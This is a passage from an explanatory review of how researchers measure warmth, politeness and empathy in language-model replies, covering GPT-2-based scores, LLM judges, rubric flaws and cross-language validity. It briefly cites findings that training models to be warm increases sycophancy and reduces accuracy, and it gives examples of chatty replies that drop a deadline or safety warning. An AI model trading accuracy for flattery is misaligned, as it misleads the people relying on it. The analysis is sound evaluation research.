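Here $s$ is the text. A score of 0 means the two totals are equal, and a positive score means the warm total is higher. The table shows the calculation for two short replies, using invented probabilities in billionths.

| Opening | "I'm sorry, that sounds hard." | "The form is due on Friday." |
|---|---|---|
| The friend said | 9.0 | 3.0 |
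| The lover said | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| The mentor said | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| The idol said | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Warm total** | **22.0** | **9.0** |
| The stranger said | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| The enemy said | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| The examiner said | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| The dictator said | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| **Cold total** | **20.0** | **10.0** |
| Ratio | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Score | 0.095 | −0.105 |

Because the program adds the probabilities before dividing, the more probable combinations count for more. "The idol said" hardly affects either score.

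This method has an advantage over counting politeness markers because it can take account of how words fit together. "Don't take it" contains no thanks or apologies, but a friend might well say it, so it wouldn't necessarily get a low score. But the score may not reflect whether advice is correct, since a friend who is wrong about ibuprofen can still sound like a friend.

Real differences between scores tend to be small. Cheng and colleagues plot log probabilities between roughly −10 and 0. These are far too high to be totals for whole passages of 300 characters, which suggests that the program averages over *tokens*, the words and word fragments that GPT-2 processes. A passage of that length has around 70 tokens, so changing the speaker in the opening would change the average only a little.

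For example, when people and ChatGPT answered the same questions, the ratio of warm to cold probabilities was about 3% lower for ChatGPT, a difference of about 0.03 in the score. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT's answers were 3% less warm, because we don't know how much less warm a difference of that size would seem to readers.

The choice of speakers also matters. Cheng and colleagues used another language model to identify the speakers that best fitted a large set of model outputs, then chose pairs that were similar in topic but different in warmth, such as "idol" and "dictator". Removing individual phrases or pairs didn't change their results. But while developing their score for human-like tone, they also tried more literal speakers, such as "human", "robot" and "AI", and the resulting scores had correlations of only about −0.08 with the final version. So small changes to a list of speakers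 can leave the results unchanged, but scores based on a different list that looks equally reasonable may measure something else.

### Four students and 120 texts

Cheng and colleagues built five scores in this way, for human-like tone, social closeness, warmth, femininity and status. To validate the scores, they had four students label 120 texts for each one. Half of the texts came from language models and half from C4, a large collection of web pages. For warmth, the students decided whether each text seemed to come from a warm or a cold speaker.

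The students knew about the project because they were working on closely related research. Cheng and colleagues saw this as useful background, but it may also have encouraged the students to look for the same features the program did. Using people who had never heard of the project would have been a stronger test.

The students' agreement on warmth was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.4. This statistic is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Texts that most of the students labelled warm scored significantly higher on average than those they labelled cold (p < 0.001). Texts with positive scores also tended to be labelled warm.

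Two groups can have different averages and still overlap a great deal. The smallest effect size for any of the five scores was a *Cohen's d* of 0.78, meaning the averages were 0.78 standard deviations apart. With that gap, if both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen warm text would outscore a randomly chosen cold one about 71% of the time. The figure for warmth could be higher, since 0.78 is the lowest of the five. It could also be lower in everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues selected texts from across the range of scores, and extreme examples are easier to tell apart.

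This is reasonable evidence that the score reflects how warm a short text sounds to a small group of American students. But the students could only choose between warm and cold, so we can't tell from their labels whether a reply scoring 0.06 sounds warmer than one scoring 0.03. Most comparisons between models depend on differences of about that size.

The students didn't rate honesty separately either. Speakers such as "mentor" and "dictator" may make the score partly reflect trustworthiness, but the "warm" and "cold" labels don't show how much.

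Long replies are also a problem, because 300 characters is only about 50 words. If an assistant opens with two sentences of sympathy and then recommends a dangerous dose, it will get the same score as if it had recommended a safe one. If it answers the question first and offers comfort at the end, the comfort may not count toward the score.

The validation also involved much older models than people use today. GPT-2 learned from text people wrote before chat assistants became common. In that text, "I'm here for you" was probably something a friend would say. Readers who have since seen it in hundreds of chatbot replies may find it less warm, but GPT-2's probabilities will stay the same.

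### Warm, close or just informal?

Cheng and colleagues compared their five scores on C4 and on five datasets used to study preferences between responses. The table shows how strongly the warmth score correlated with each of the other four.

| Dataset | Human-like tone | Closeness | Femininity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.28 | −0.24 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.43 | −0.46 |
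| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.44 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.24 | −0.22 |
| LMSys | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| PRISM | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.43 |

In every dataset, warmth was most strongly related to closeness. The two scores shared 14% to 38% of their variation (the square of their correlation). They overlap partly because friends are usually both warm and close, and partly because both scores are designed with "friend" on one side and "The stranger said" on the other.

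The warmth score is more distinct than some of the others. Across the preference data, the score for human-like tone (HumT) had a correlation of 0.87 with closeness, −0.80 with status, 0.47 with femininity and 0.45 with warmth. HumT compares "He said" and "She said" with "It said", so it shares no openings with the closeness score. Even so, HumT and closeness are so strongly correlated that reporting both would add little.

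This gives the warmth score some discriminant validity, but all five scores come from the same model and the same 300 characters. A quirk in how GPT-2 handles text such as questions or lists could therefore affect several scores at once. To rule that out, researchers would need to measure warmth and closeness another way, such as by asking readers, and check whether the two measures of warmth agree more with each other than with the measures of closeness.

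The link with femininity is a concern because it matches a common stereotype. If GPT-2 learned from text in which writers often made women sound warm, some words may score as warm partly because people associate them with women.

Informality could also explain part of the score. Cheng and colleagues used LIWC to compare the quarter of texts that scored warmest with the quarter that scored coldest. The warm texts had more personal pronouns, especially "you", and a more positive tone. The cold texts had longer words and sentences, more articles such as "the", and more words about politics and power. Apart from the positive tone and the political words, these are largely the differences between a chat and an official letter.

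Their examples also suggest that both topic and informality affect the score. "Hello! I love you too." scored high, as it should, but so did "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?", which is about friendship but isn't especially kind. "This election used FPTP" scored low, although it is a statement about a voting system and isn't unkind.

Researchers who use SocioT Warmth have interpreted it partly as a measure of informality. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used it to track models during training in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and they say that low scores indicate more formal or distant styles. Their later version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), defines warmth as including trustworthiness, but lists "informal register" among the patterns they used to produce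 it.

Suppose a model tells the woman who has until Friday to appeal against the council's decision, "An appeal remains possible, but the form must be submitted by Friday." This reply would probably get a low warmth score because it sounds official and doesn't say "you". The reply "You can still appeal, but you don't need the hassle, so I'd leave it" would probably score higher because it is chatty and says "you" twice, even though it leaves out the deadline.

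Researchers could test for this by rewriting several hundred replies in a formal and an informal style without changing their content. If readers found both versions equally warm but the scores differed, informality would be distorting the measure. If readers also found the informal versions warmer, the program would be detecting something that does make replies seem warmer. The LIWC comparison can't distinguish these possibilities because its texts differed in content as well as style.

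### Do people prefer warmer replies?

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether their scores were related to people's preferences by comparing preferred and rejected responses to the same prompts. They focused on human-like tone. The comparison provides only limited criterion evidence, because people don't always want a warm reply.

In all five preference datasets, the preferred responses were slightly less human-like on average. The difference was 4% in PRISM, which records the choices of about 1,500 people in 75 countries, and 1% or 2% in the others. These percentages again refer to a ratio of probabilities. With hundreds of thousands of examples, even small differences can be statistically significant.

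In PRISM, the preferred replies were 3% to 5% less human-like for religion, relationships, elections, popular culture and careers. For greetings, they were 3% more human-like, which makes sense if people would rather read "Hi! How can I help you?" than "State your query," but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Warmth scores hardly differed between preferred and other replies. In PRISM they were about 1% lower for preferred replies, and in the other four datasets the difference rounded to zero. Cheng and colleagues also looked at replies from a language model that was trying to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The replies that changed people's minds had warmth scores about 1% lower than those that didn't. The warmth score is therefore very little help in predicting which replies people will like or find convincing.

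The preferences may have little to do with tone. When one user asked "how old are you?", the model Dolly claimed to be 30, while the model Koala replied that it was an AI. The user preferred Koala's reply, which was less human-like but also true. The two replies in such a pair usually come from different models, and a better model may give more accurate answers as well as fewer pleasantries.

For a more controlled comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to sound less human-like, with a method called DumT. They selected 500 pairs of responses in which the preferred response also had the lower HumT score, and trained the model to favour responses like the preferred ones. The new version had significantly lower HumT scores than the original, and its overall score on RewardBench, a test of whether a model favours the better of two answers, rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

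That improvement is hard to interpret because the test partly rewards style. In one set of mathematics questions, the word "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. In one set of everyday requests, the new model's score fell from 0.91 to 0.12. The correct choices in the chat part of the test tended to be more human-like, and some opened with phrases such as "Sure, I can help with that!"

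Cheng and colleagues then asked people in the United States to compare the two versions' replies to 500 prompts, with three people judging each pair. The judges preferred the less human-like reply for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people disliked a human-like tone when both replies came from closely related models.

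The raters' comments are more informative than the totals. Some liked the original model because it was friendly, personable or engaging. Others found it too friendly, and one complained of "bestie vibes" in an answer about why the sky is blue. Those who chose the less human-like replies often described them as less wordy or more to the point, so they may have been responding to length and detail as much as to warmth.

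Some raters thought friendly phrases from a machine were insincere. One prompt came from a parent asking how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The original model began by saying how sorry it was, while the new version went straight to the advice. A rater preferred the new version and disliked the AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". HumT would tend to score the condolence as human-like, and SocioT would probably score it as warm, but this rater saw it as a false claim about the model's feelings. The study can't show whether the parent would have found it comforting, because the raters were reading other people's questions.

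## Do language models judge politeness and warmth better than word counts do?

A marker count uses only the words of a reply, but a language model judging the reply can also use the question. If a parent asks whether a baby can have honey, the model could detect that a courteous reply doesn't answer the question. Whether it lowers the score for this omission depends largely on what the researcher asked it to rate.

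### How researchers set up a judge

The researcher writes a prompt that contains the text, a *rubric* defining the quality to be scored, and a scale. Many prompts also include example replies for each score. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) describes such a prompt for warmth. For each reply, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives the user's latest message, the reply, and examples for each band of the scale. The study concerns models that handle speech, but the judge receives only text, so tone of voice doesn't affect the score.

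A researcher can ask a language model to rate one reply or to choose between two. Ratings of single replies are easy to average but can be unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common score for that response. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, with many ties.

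Comparing two replies makes the judge distinguish between similar ones, but the reply it prefers may still be cold. Its preference is also less trustworthy when the two scores are close. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people agreed with a judge more often about which of two conversations was more empathic when the judge's overall scores for them were further apart.

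With either method, a judge can in principle handle cases that a marker count gets wrong. It can treat "It wasn't terrible" as milder than "It was terrible", and "You can still appeal" as good news. How well judges do this in practice has to be tested.

### Can a judge recognise politeness strategies?

In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues tested a judge on remarks that language models made while playing Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The researchers had a model rewrite 13 of these remarks using each of four of Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies: bald, positive politeness, negative politeness and off record. Two of the researchers then labelled all 52 versions without knowing which strategy each was meant to use.

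The judge, GPT Luna 5.6, received each remark, its speaker and the phase of the game. It first had to name what the speaker was doing, such as accusing or recommending, and then decide how directly the speaker did it. It labelled each remark three times, and the majority label counted.

The two researchers chose the same strategy for 43 of the 52 remarks. The judge matched them on 39 of those 43, or 91%. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.88:

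$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Leaving out the nine disputed remarks made the test easier. On all 52 remarks, the judge agreed with one researcher 42 times and with the other 43 times, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. That is still a good result, since a marker count has no obvious way to detect a hint.

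The judge did less well on 135 pieces of feedback on performances from Zhao and Hawkins's study, matching 70% of the labels (kappa = 0.59).

| Label in the older set | Remarks | Judge agreed | Judge chose "bald" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Positive politeness | 45 | 32 | 11 |
| Negative politeness | 45 | 31 | 10 |
| Off record | 14 | 1 | 11 |

The judge found only one of the 14 off-record remarks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way the labels were assigned. The people who checked them knew the speaker's private opinion, shown in hearts. "It was interesting" is a veiled criticism if the speaker gave the performance no hearts, and mild but sincere praise if the speaker gave it all three. The words are the same in both cases, so no person, word count or judge model can tell them apart unless a researcher supplies the speaker's opinion.

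Hidden opinions don't explain most of the judge's errors, though, since only 13 of its 40 disagreements with the labels were over off-record remarks. Another 21 were over remarks labeled as positive or negative politeness that the judge called bald. In total, it called 63 remarks bald, and only 31 of them had that label. Some of the labels are also debatable. The off-record group includes "It was not good", which most people would probably call direct.

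Li and colleagues then used the judge to label 1,429 remarks from ordinary games, and it labeled 88% of them bald. If it missed politeness in these remarks, as it did in the feedback, the players were more polite than that figure suggests. Its three runs agreed on 85% of all the remarks, but most of that agreement was on remarks labeled bald. They split on 81 of the 178 other remarks.

The two researchers also decided whether each rewrite kept the meaning of the original, and here they hardly agreed beyond chance. They gave the same answer for 37 of the 52 remarks, or 71%. But one said yes to 46 and the other to 37, so chance alone would produce about 66% agreement:

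$p_e = \dfrac{46}{52} \times \dfrac{37}{52} + \dfrac{6}{52} \times \dfrac{15}{52} = 0.6627$

$\kappa = \dfrac{0.7115 - 0.6627}{1 - 0.6627} \approx 0.14$

The two researchers' kappa for the choice of strategy was 0.77. Off-record rewrites caused most of the problems, and both researchers thought the meaning had survived in only one of the 13. In one case, an accusation that a player looked like a wolf protecting his partner became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." This is clearly a hint, but it is much harder to tell whether it still conveys the accusation. When an assistant corrects a price or a dose, the user most needs the correction to be clear.

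### One politeness rubric, item by item

A language model judge that understands context well can still follow a poor rubric. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, introduced OmniBehavior, a benchmark that tests how well language models imitate 200 real users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They compared real and simulated customers' messages to customer service using a politeness rubric with five items, each scored from 0 to 4.

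| Item | What earns a 4 | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness markers | Many thanks, apologies and courteous phrases | Use of conventional polite wording |
| Hedging language | Many softeners, such as "could you" and "perhaps" | Indirectness, and sometimes uncertainty |
| Blame avoidance | No blame, and possibly accepting some | Reluctance to accuse |
| Emotional control | Complete calm | Composure |
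| Face saving | Clear understanding or consideration for the other person | Concern for face |

For the first item, the judge does roughly what a word count does. "Could you" may count toward both of the first two items because it is a courteous phrase and a softener. Neither item penalizes excess, so a fifth apology can raise the score but never lower it.

The blame-avoidance item ignores whether the blame is fair. One real customer complained that a seller still hadn't sent an electric comb they had been waiting for since 22 September. The complaint may be justified, but a customer who blamed nobody would score higher. Using this item on an assistant could reward apologies for mistakes the assistant hadn't made.

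Emotional control is a different construct from politeness, and it can work against warmth. An insult delivered calmly could get a 4, while "I'm so happy for you!!" might lose points for its excitement. Face saving comes closest to politeness theory, but the two ends of its scale measure different things. The lowest score describes commands, which threaten negative face, and the highest describes understanding, which mostly addresses positive face. "Call an ambulance now. You're right to be frightened" contains both a command and understanding, so it has no obvious score.

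The judge also receives only the customer's message from the conversation, so its score can't reflect whether the parcel was late. This leaves its main advantage over a marker count unused.

These faults are a limited problem for Chen, Xu and colleagues' purpose. The simulated customers scored higher than real ones on all five items, and a comparison of vocabulary supported this result. Real customers wrote about refunds, fakes and broken goods, while the simulated ones favoured phrases such as "May I ask". This is fair evidence that the simulations were too polite.

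The faults would be serious if somebody added up the items to judge an assistant's character, because a judge could follow the rubric perfectly and still rank an insult above a warning. The insult "Perhaps you could ask someone brighter to explain it" might get 4 for hedging, 2 for blame avoidance, 4 for emotional control, and 0 for markers and face saving, for a total of 10. The warning "Stop! Don't give her that honey!" might get 4 for blame avoidance, 1 for emotional control, and 0 for the other three items, for a total of 5.

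### Do length, tone and familiar style affect the score?

Researchers have often suspected that language models used as judges favour long answers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three judge models rate replies from 25 language models. One quality they rated was verbosity, which here meant unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the people's ratings at 0.44.

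The judges seem to have relied more on length than people did, but some of the difference is noise, because the human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives about 0.79, an estimate of what perfectly reliable human ratings would show. On that estimate, people relied on length nearly as much as the judges did.

Evidence on length bias from other tasks is mixed too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges that found almost no preference for longer answers. The bias probably depends on the judge, the task and the labels researchers use to check it.

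*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines sentiment bias as a tendency to mistake polite or emotional wording for quality. This is an error when the judge is rating accuracy, but a judge of politeness is supposed to respond to tone. Sensitivity to tone is also a bias if a researcher asks how caring a reply is and the judge scores bad advice highly because it opens sympathetically.

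Judges may also favour their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a study of ten judges, reports that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another model's can bias ratings. Contreras guarded against self-preference by never using a judge to rate models from its own developer. However, *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that GPT-4o scored its own replies no higher, relative to human ratings, than it scored other models' replies.

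Having a model judge only other models' replies doesn't prevent bias if it gives higher scores to a style that many models share. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave near-perfect scores to dialogues written by a GPT model. Crowdworkers gave the same dialogues 4.03 out of 5 for general empathy and 3.87 for the sense of security they conveyed. For most of the other models, Gemini's scores correlated moderately or strongly with the human scores.

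Even judges that rank texts equally well can differ in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score student essays, including 977 in Portuguese on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average strictness differed by up to 219 points. Moving to a newer version of a judge shifted scores by up to 133 points. The study used essays rather than chatbot replies, but a developer who upgraded the judge between two releases of a chatbot could easily mistake a more lenient judge for a warmer model.

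### When one impression affects every rating

In what psychologists call the *halo effect*, a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities. For example, a teacher might give a likeable pupil higher marks for spelling. The same effect could make a warm reply seem more accurate, or a useful one seem warmer.

Kadambi and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who talked to Gemini. Going from low to high warmth raised ratings of the chatbot's usefulness by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale, while going from low to high competence raised them by 3.02. The effect of warmth may not be entirely a halo effect, because people can find encouragement useful, especially when they want relationship advice.

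Judge models also show halo effects. In Sunkavalli's study, scores for separate qualities of an essay tended to move together when the judge gave them all in one call, even after a statistical model accounted for how good the essay was. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved this effect. There was no credible evidence that the judges were more prone to halo effects than trained human raters.

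When a judge rates several criteria together, one score may influence another, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges rate one criterion at a time. The OmniBehavior rubric instead describes the task as analysing politeness, then requires five "independent" scores in one answer. A judge that scores a message as polite overall might also raise its score for emotional control.

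Human experts can also give several scores that contain little more information than one. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, measured this overlap with the *variance inflation factor*:

$\mathrm{VIF} = \dfrac{1}{1 - R^2}$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one item that the other items can predict. A factor above 10 means they can predict more than 90% of it. On a questionnaire about how a reply would make someone feel (understood, accepted, cared for and so on), eight of the nine items had factors above 10. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the experts formed one impression and reported it nine times, or whether these feelings really go together.

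### How well do judges agree with people about empathy?

More studies have tested judges on empathy than on warmth, but the definitions overlap. For instance, the rubric in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) defines empathy partly as the emotional warmth a response expresses.

Kumar and colleagues collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, crowdworkers and three language models answered 21 questions drawn from four questionnaires. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. Agreement varied widely by question.

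| What the question asks about | Experts with each other | Experts with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Exploring their experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Expressing warmth, compassion or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Understanding their feelings overall | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing their emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Agreement was generally highest for behaviour that is easy to see in the text, such as asking a question, and lower where raters had to guess at intentions or feelings. The judge did worst at recognising when someone's emotions had been dismissed. One reply that the experts called dismissive included the line "we all wish things were different", which can pass for sympathy. A developer would particularly want to catch replies like that.

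Other studies also find useful but uneven agreement. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, GPT-4o's empathy scores correlated at 0.652 with the average ratings of three people. Badawi and colleagues found that four judges gave inflated scores compared with three people who had psychiatric training. The judges' agreement with these experts was less certain for empathy than for guidance and informativeness.

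Experts may be the wrong standard. For six of the nine feelings on the questionnaire, crowdworkers agreed more closely than experts did with the people who had received the support. The median kappa with the recipients was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers simply both tend to rate generously. Either way, a judge that matches experts could be a poor guide to how the person in the conversation felt.

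### Why agreement isn't validity

Suppose that friendly phrasing has a correlation of 0.8 with a judge's scores and 0.8 with human ratings, and that the scores and ratings have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other will then be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, close to the 0.652 for empathy in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*. If friendly phrasing is unrelated to whether replies meet people's needs, neither the judge nor the raters will have measured whether they do. The raters in that study may not have relied on phrasing, but a correlation of this size doesn't rule it out.

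In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people rated replies to 101 posts from Reddit users seeking support. Replies by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology. The models' replies tended to follow a template. A template that supplies the expected sympathy every time could please both human raters and language model judges, whether or not it suits the person who wrote the post.

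Human ratings can also depend on things outside the text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), advice labelled as written by a person had an average quality rating of 3.91, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as written by AI. A judge trained to match the ratings of the human-labelled advice would reproduce people's reactions to the label as well as to the advice.

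Chen, Chen and colleagues built simple programs that used only the surface form of answers. The programs matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbots' answers. A judge could therefore agree with many of the votes without assessing what the answers said.

Researchers still report agreement more often than any other evidence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed studies that used language models as measuring instruments and found that validation was limited and mostly convergent. One study had a model label headlines for four concepts but checked the labels for only one. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because they can share the same bias. Averaging repeated ratings from one judge makes its score steadier but not more accurate.

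Chen, Chen and colleagues propose a stricter test that changes the text in two ways. Some edits change the wording but leave the quality of interest alone, so the judge's verdict should stay the same. Others change the quality itself, sometimes with only a word or two, so the verdict should change. They calculate one figure for each:

$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)]$ for edits that leave the quality alone

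$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)]$ for edits that change it

Here $x$ is the original text, $Tx$ is the edited one, and $J$ is the judge's verdict. A good judge needs both a high $S$ and a high $R$, because a judge that gave every text the same score would have a perfect $S$ of 1 but an $R$ of 0.

In one test, seven judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Human raters confirmed which edits to the claims should change the verdict. When the judges were set to ignore at least 90% of the irrelevant edits, they ignored 94.5% of them ($S$ = 0.945) but caught only about a third of the edits that should have changed the verdict ($R$ = 0.319). They were better at noticing when an edit widened a claim to cover more cases than when it replaced a hedge such as "may improve" with more confident wording.

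Judges of warmth might do better or worse than judges of scientific claims. A comparable edit would delete the botulism warning from a kind reply to the parent and leave the kind wording unchanged. A judge that rates how warm the reply sounds should give both versions the same score, while a judge that rates how well the reply protects the baby should score the edited version much lower.

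## Do the scores mean the same thing across languages and dialects?

A judge model that detects a missing botulism warning in English could fail to detect the same omission in Hindi. Even if it detected the omission in both languages, its politeness scores might not be comparable, because Hindi speakers may show politeness in ways that the judge doesn't score as polite. Measurement invariance means that equal scores reflect equal amounts of the quality being measured, and psychologists usually test for it in three steps.

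### Structure, loadings and intercepts

The tests treat each indicator, such as a questionnaire item or a count of one kind of politeness marker, as a straight-line function of the underlying quality:

$x = a + b\eta + e$

Here $x$ is the count, $\eta$ (eta) is how polite the reply really is, on a scale common to both groups, and $e$ is random error. The *loading* $b$ is how much the count rises with each unit of politeness. The *intercept* $a$ is the expected count when $\eta$ is 0.

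*Configural invariance* means that the same markers indicate the same quality in both groups. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that without it, researchers can't compare scale scores across the groups at all. It likely fails for Persian *taarof*, because a classifier trained on English has probably never learned to detect ritual refusals.

*Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings, which means that one more unit of politeness raises the count by the same amount in each group. Researchers can then compare relationships across groups, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data. For example, they can test whether politeness goes with users' satisfaction as strongly in one country as in another. *Scalar invariance* also requires equal intercepts. *AI adoption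 and student success among EFL learners* notes that researchers need scalar invariance to compare averages. They therefore need it before they can say that a chatbot is politer in English than in Hindi.

An example with invented figures shows what goes wrong when the later steps fail. Suppose a program counts thanks and apologies in three languages.

| Language | Expected count | Ordinary reply ($\eta = 0$) | Politer reply ($\eta = 2$) |
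|---|---|---|---|
| English | $3 + \eta$ | 3 | 5 |
| Language B | $2 + \eta$ | 2 | 4 |
| Language C | $3 + 0.5\eta$ | 3 | 4 |

An ordinary reply in language B is as polite as one in English but scores a point lower, perhaps because speakers of B show the same consideration through a verb ending that the program doesn't count. The two languages have the same loading, or rise in score per unit of politeness, so if a developer makes both assistants two units politer, both scores rise by 2. In language C, the loading is half as large, so the same improvement raises the score by only 1 and looks half as successful.

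Researchers infer $\eta$ from how several indicators vary together, then check whether one set of loadings and intercepts fits every group. This check can reveal that thanks are unusually rare in language B compared with apologies. But if every marker is rarer in B in proportion to its loading, the data look the same as if speakers of B were less polite, and only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. Programs that give a single number, such as SocioT Warmth, have no separate indicators to compare, so a researcher would have to add some, such as ratings by native speakers.

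### Does "polite" mean the same thing everywhere?

Before comparing markers, researchers need to know whether people in each group have the same quality in mind. Kato's *Cross-cultural Analysis of the Concept of Politeness* reports a study of ten Americans and ten Japanese people living in Arizona, nearly all of them graduate students. They ranked seven words by how close they were to "polite" or its usual Japanese translation, *teineina*. All ten Japanese participants ranked "well-mannered" first or second, and seven ranked "respectful" that high. Four Americans ranked "friendly" second or third, but no Japanese participant considered it close.

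Kato also asked how polite certain acts would be between a student and a professor. The two groups gave similar answers about acts based on negative politeness, such as apologising, but the Americans found acts based on positive politeness more polite than the other group did. Both groups considered negative politeness more polite than positive politeness, which suggests that the Americans did not simply equate politeness with friendliness.

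Twenty people are too few to represent two countries, and the Japanese participants' views may have changed while they lived in the United States. But if the pattern holds more widely, a program that learned from American ratings would give higher politeness scores for friendliness that many Japanese readers wouldn't call *teineina*. Its scores might be fairly comparable for apologies but much less so for jokes and compliments.

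Kato chose the words and asked only how close the others were to one of them. Pizziconi's method in *The lexical mapping of politeness in British English and Japanese* reveals more of the structure. She asked native speakers to judge the similarity of pairs of words such as "polite", "kind" and "considerate", mapped the words in two dimensions for each language, and interpreted the dimensions. This comes close to testing configural invariance for the concept itself. If the dimensions differ, the two groups of raters may be organising their judgements differently even when a dictionary treats their words as equivalent.

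Meanings can also differ within one language. Culpeper, O'Driscoll and Hardaker used the Oxford English Corpus to study which words tend to occur with "polite" in British and American English. *what 'polite' means* (Separated by Common Language, 2023) is a linguist's summary of their results. In British texts, "polite" was associated with a group of words including "sensible", "straightforward" and "fair", and the American texts had no equivalent group. "Respectful" was grouped with "courteous" in the British data but with "compassionate" and "humane" in the American data.

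In tweets from a 36-hour period, British users also often wrote "respectful" ironically, while about 17% of American uses of "friendly" had a negative connotation, for example that the person was untrustworthy. A British and an American rater scoring a reply for "respect" could therefore have somewhat different qualities in mind. Classifiers trained on the Stanford Politeness Corpus may fit British usage less well, since its raters all lived in the United States.

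Differences between countries are often less clear-cut than people expect. *Evaluation of politeness* predicted that Japanese participants would value attentiveness more than British ones. They did in two situations, but the British participants valued it more in two others. *Conceptualizing politeness in Japanese and Greek* (2017) compared 200 female students and found significant similarities along with some differences. So we can't infer from two countries' reputations whether a score is comparable between them.

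### An English classifier in nine languages

*TyDiP* is the broadest of the multilingual tests. Srinivasan and Choi collected 500 requests in each of nine languages from Wikipedia editors' talk pages, and three people rated each request from −3 to 3. Srinivasan and Choi trained a multilingual language model on the English requests from the 2013 study. As in that study, they tested the model only on the most polite and least polite quarters of requests, so guessing would be right half the time.

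| Language | Classifier accuracy | Average correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.8% | 0.39 |
| Afrikaans | 85.6% | 0.37 |
| Vietnamese | 84.4% | 0.41 |
| Spanish | 84.0% | 0.52 |
| French | 82.0% | 0.53 |
| Hungarian | 81.2% | 0.52 |
| Korean | 78.4% | 0.60 |
| Tamil | 78.0% | 0.33 |
| Russian | 66.8% | 0.51 |

The classifier scored 89.2% on English, so most of what it learned carried over. People did better, with about 90% accuracy when Srinivasan and Choi compared one rater with the other two. The classifier trailed them by at least ten points in six languages. Raters agreed most in Korean, yet the classifier did relatively badly there, so its errors can't be explained by requests that people couldn't judge either.

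Part of the success may come from how Srinivasan and Choi chose the raters. They had candidates score five requests that an English-trained classifier had confidently labelled very polite or very impolite, then dropped candidates whose scores were far from its predictions. This is a sensible way to catch careless workers, and researchers who knew four of the languages checked the process. But it could also exclude careful people whose sense of politeness differed from the English pattern, which would make politeness look more universal than it is.

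The scores also can't show whether Korean editors are politer than French ones. Srinivasan and Choi standardised each rater's scores to an average of 0, then labelled the same share of requests polite in every language. In the invented example, this would remove the misleading gap between English and language B, but it would also remove a genuine gap. A common set of texts could help to link the scales. The raters did score some English requests, but they agreed less about those (an average correlation of 0.36) than about requests in their own language (0.46).

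To study individual politeness markers, Srinivasan and Choi translated English word lists automatically. "Please" was associated with higher politeness in every language except Spanish, and most other markers behaved fairly consistently. Korean and Tamil had more exceptions, though some may be translation errors. Lists translated from English also miss markers with no English equivalent, such as Korean verb endings.

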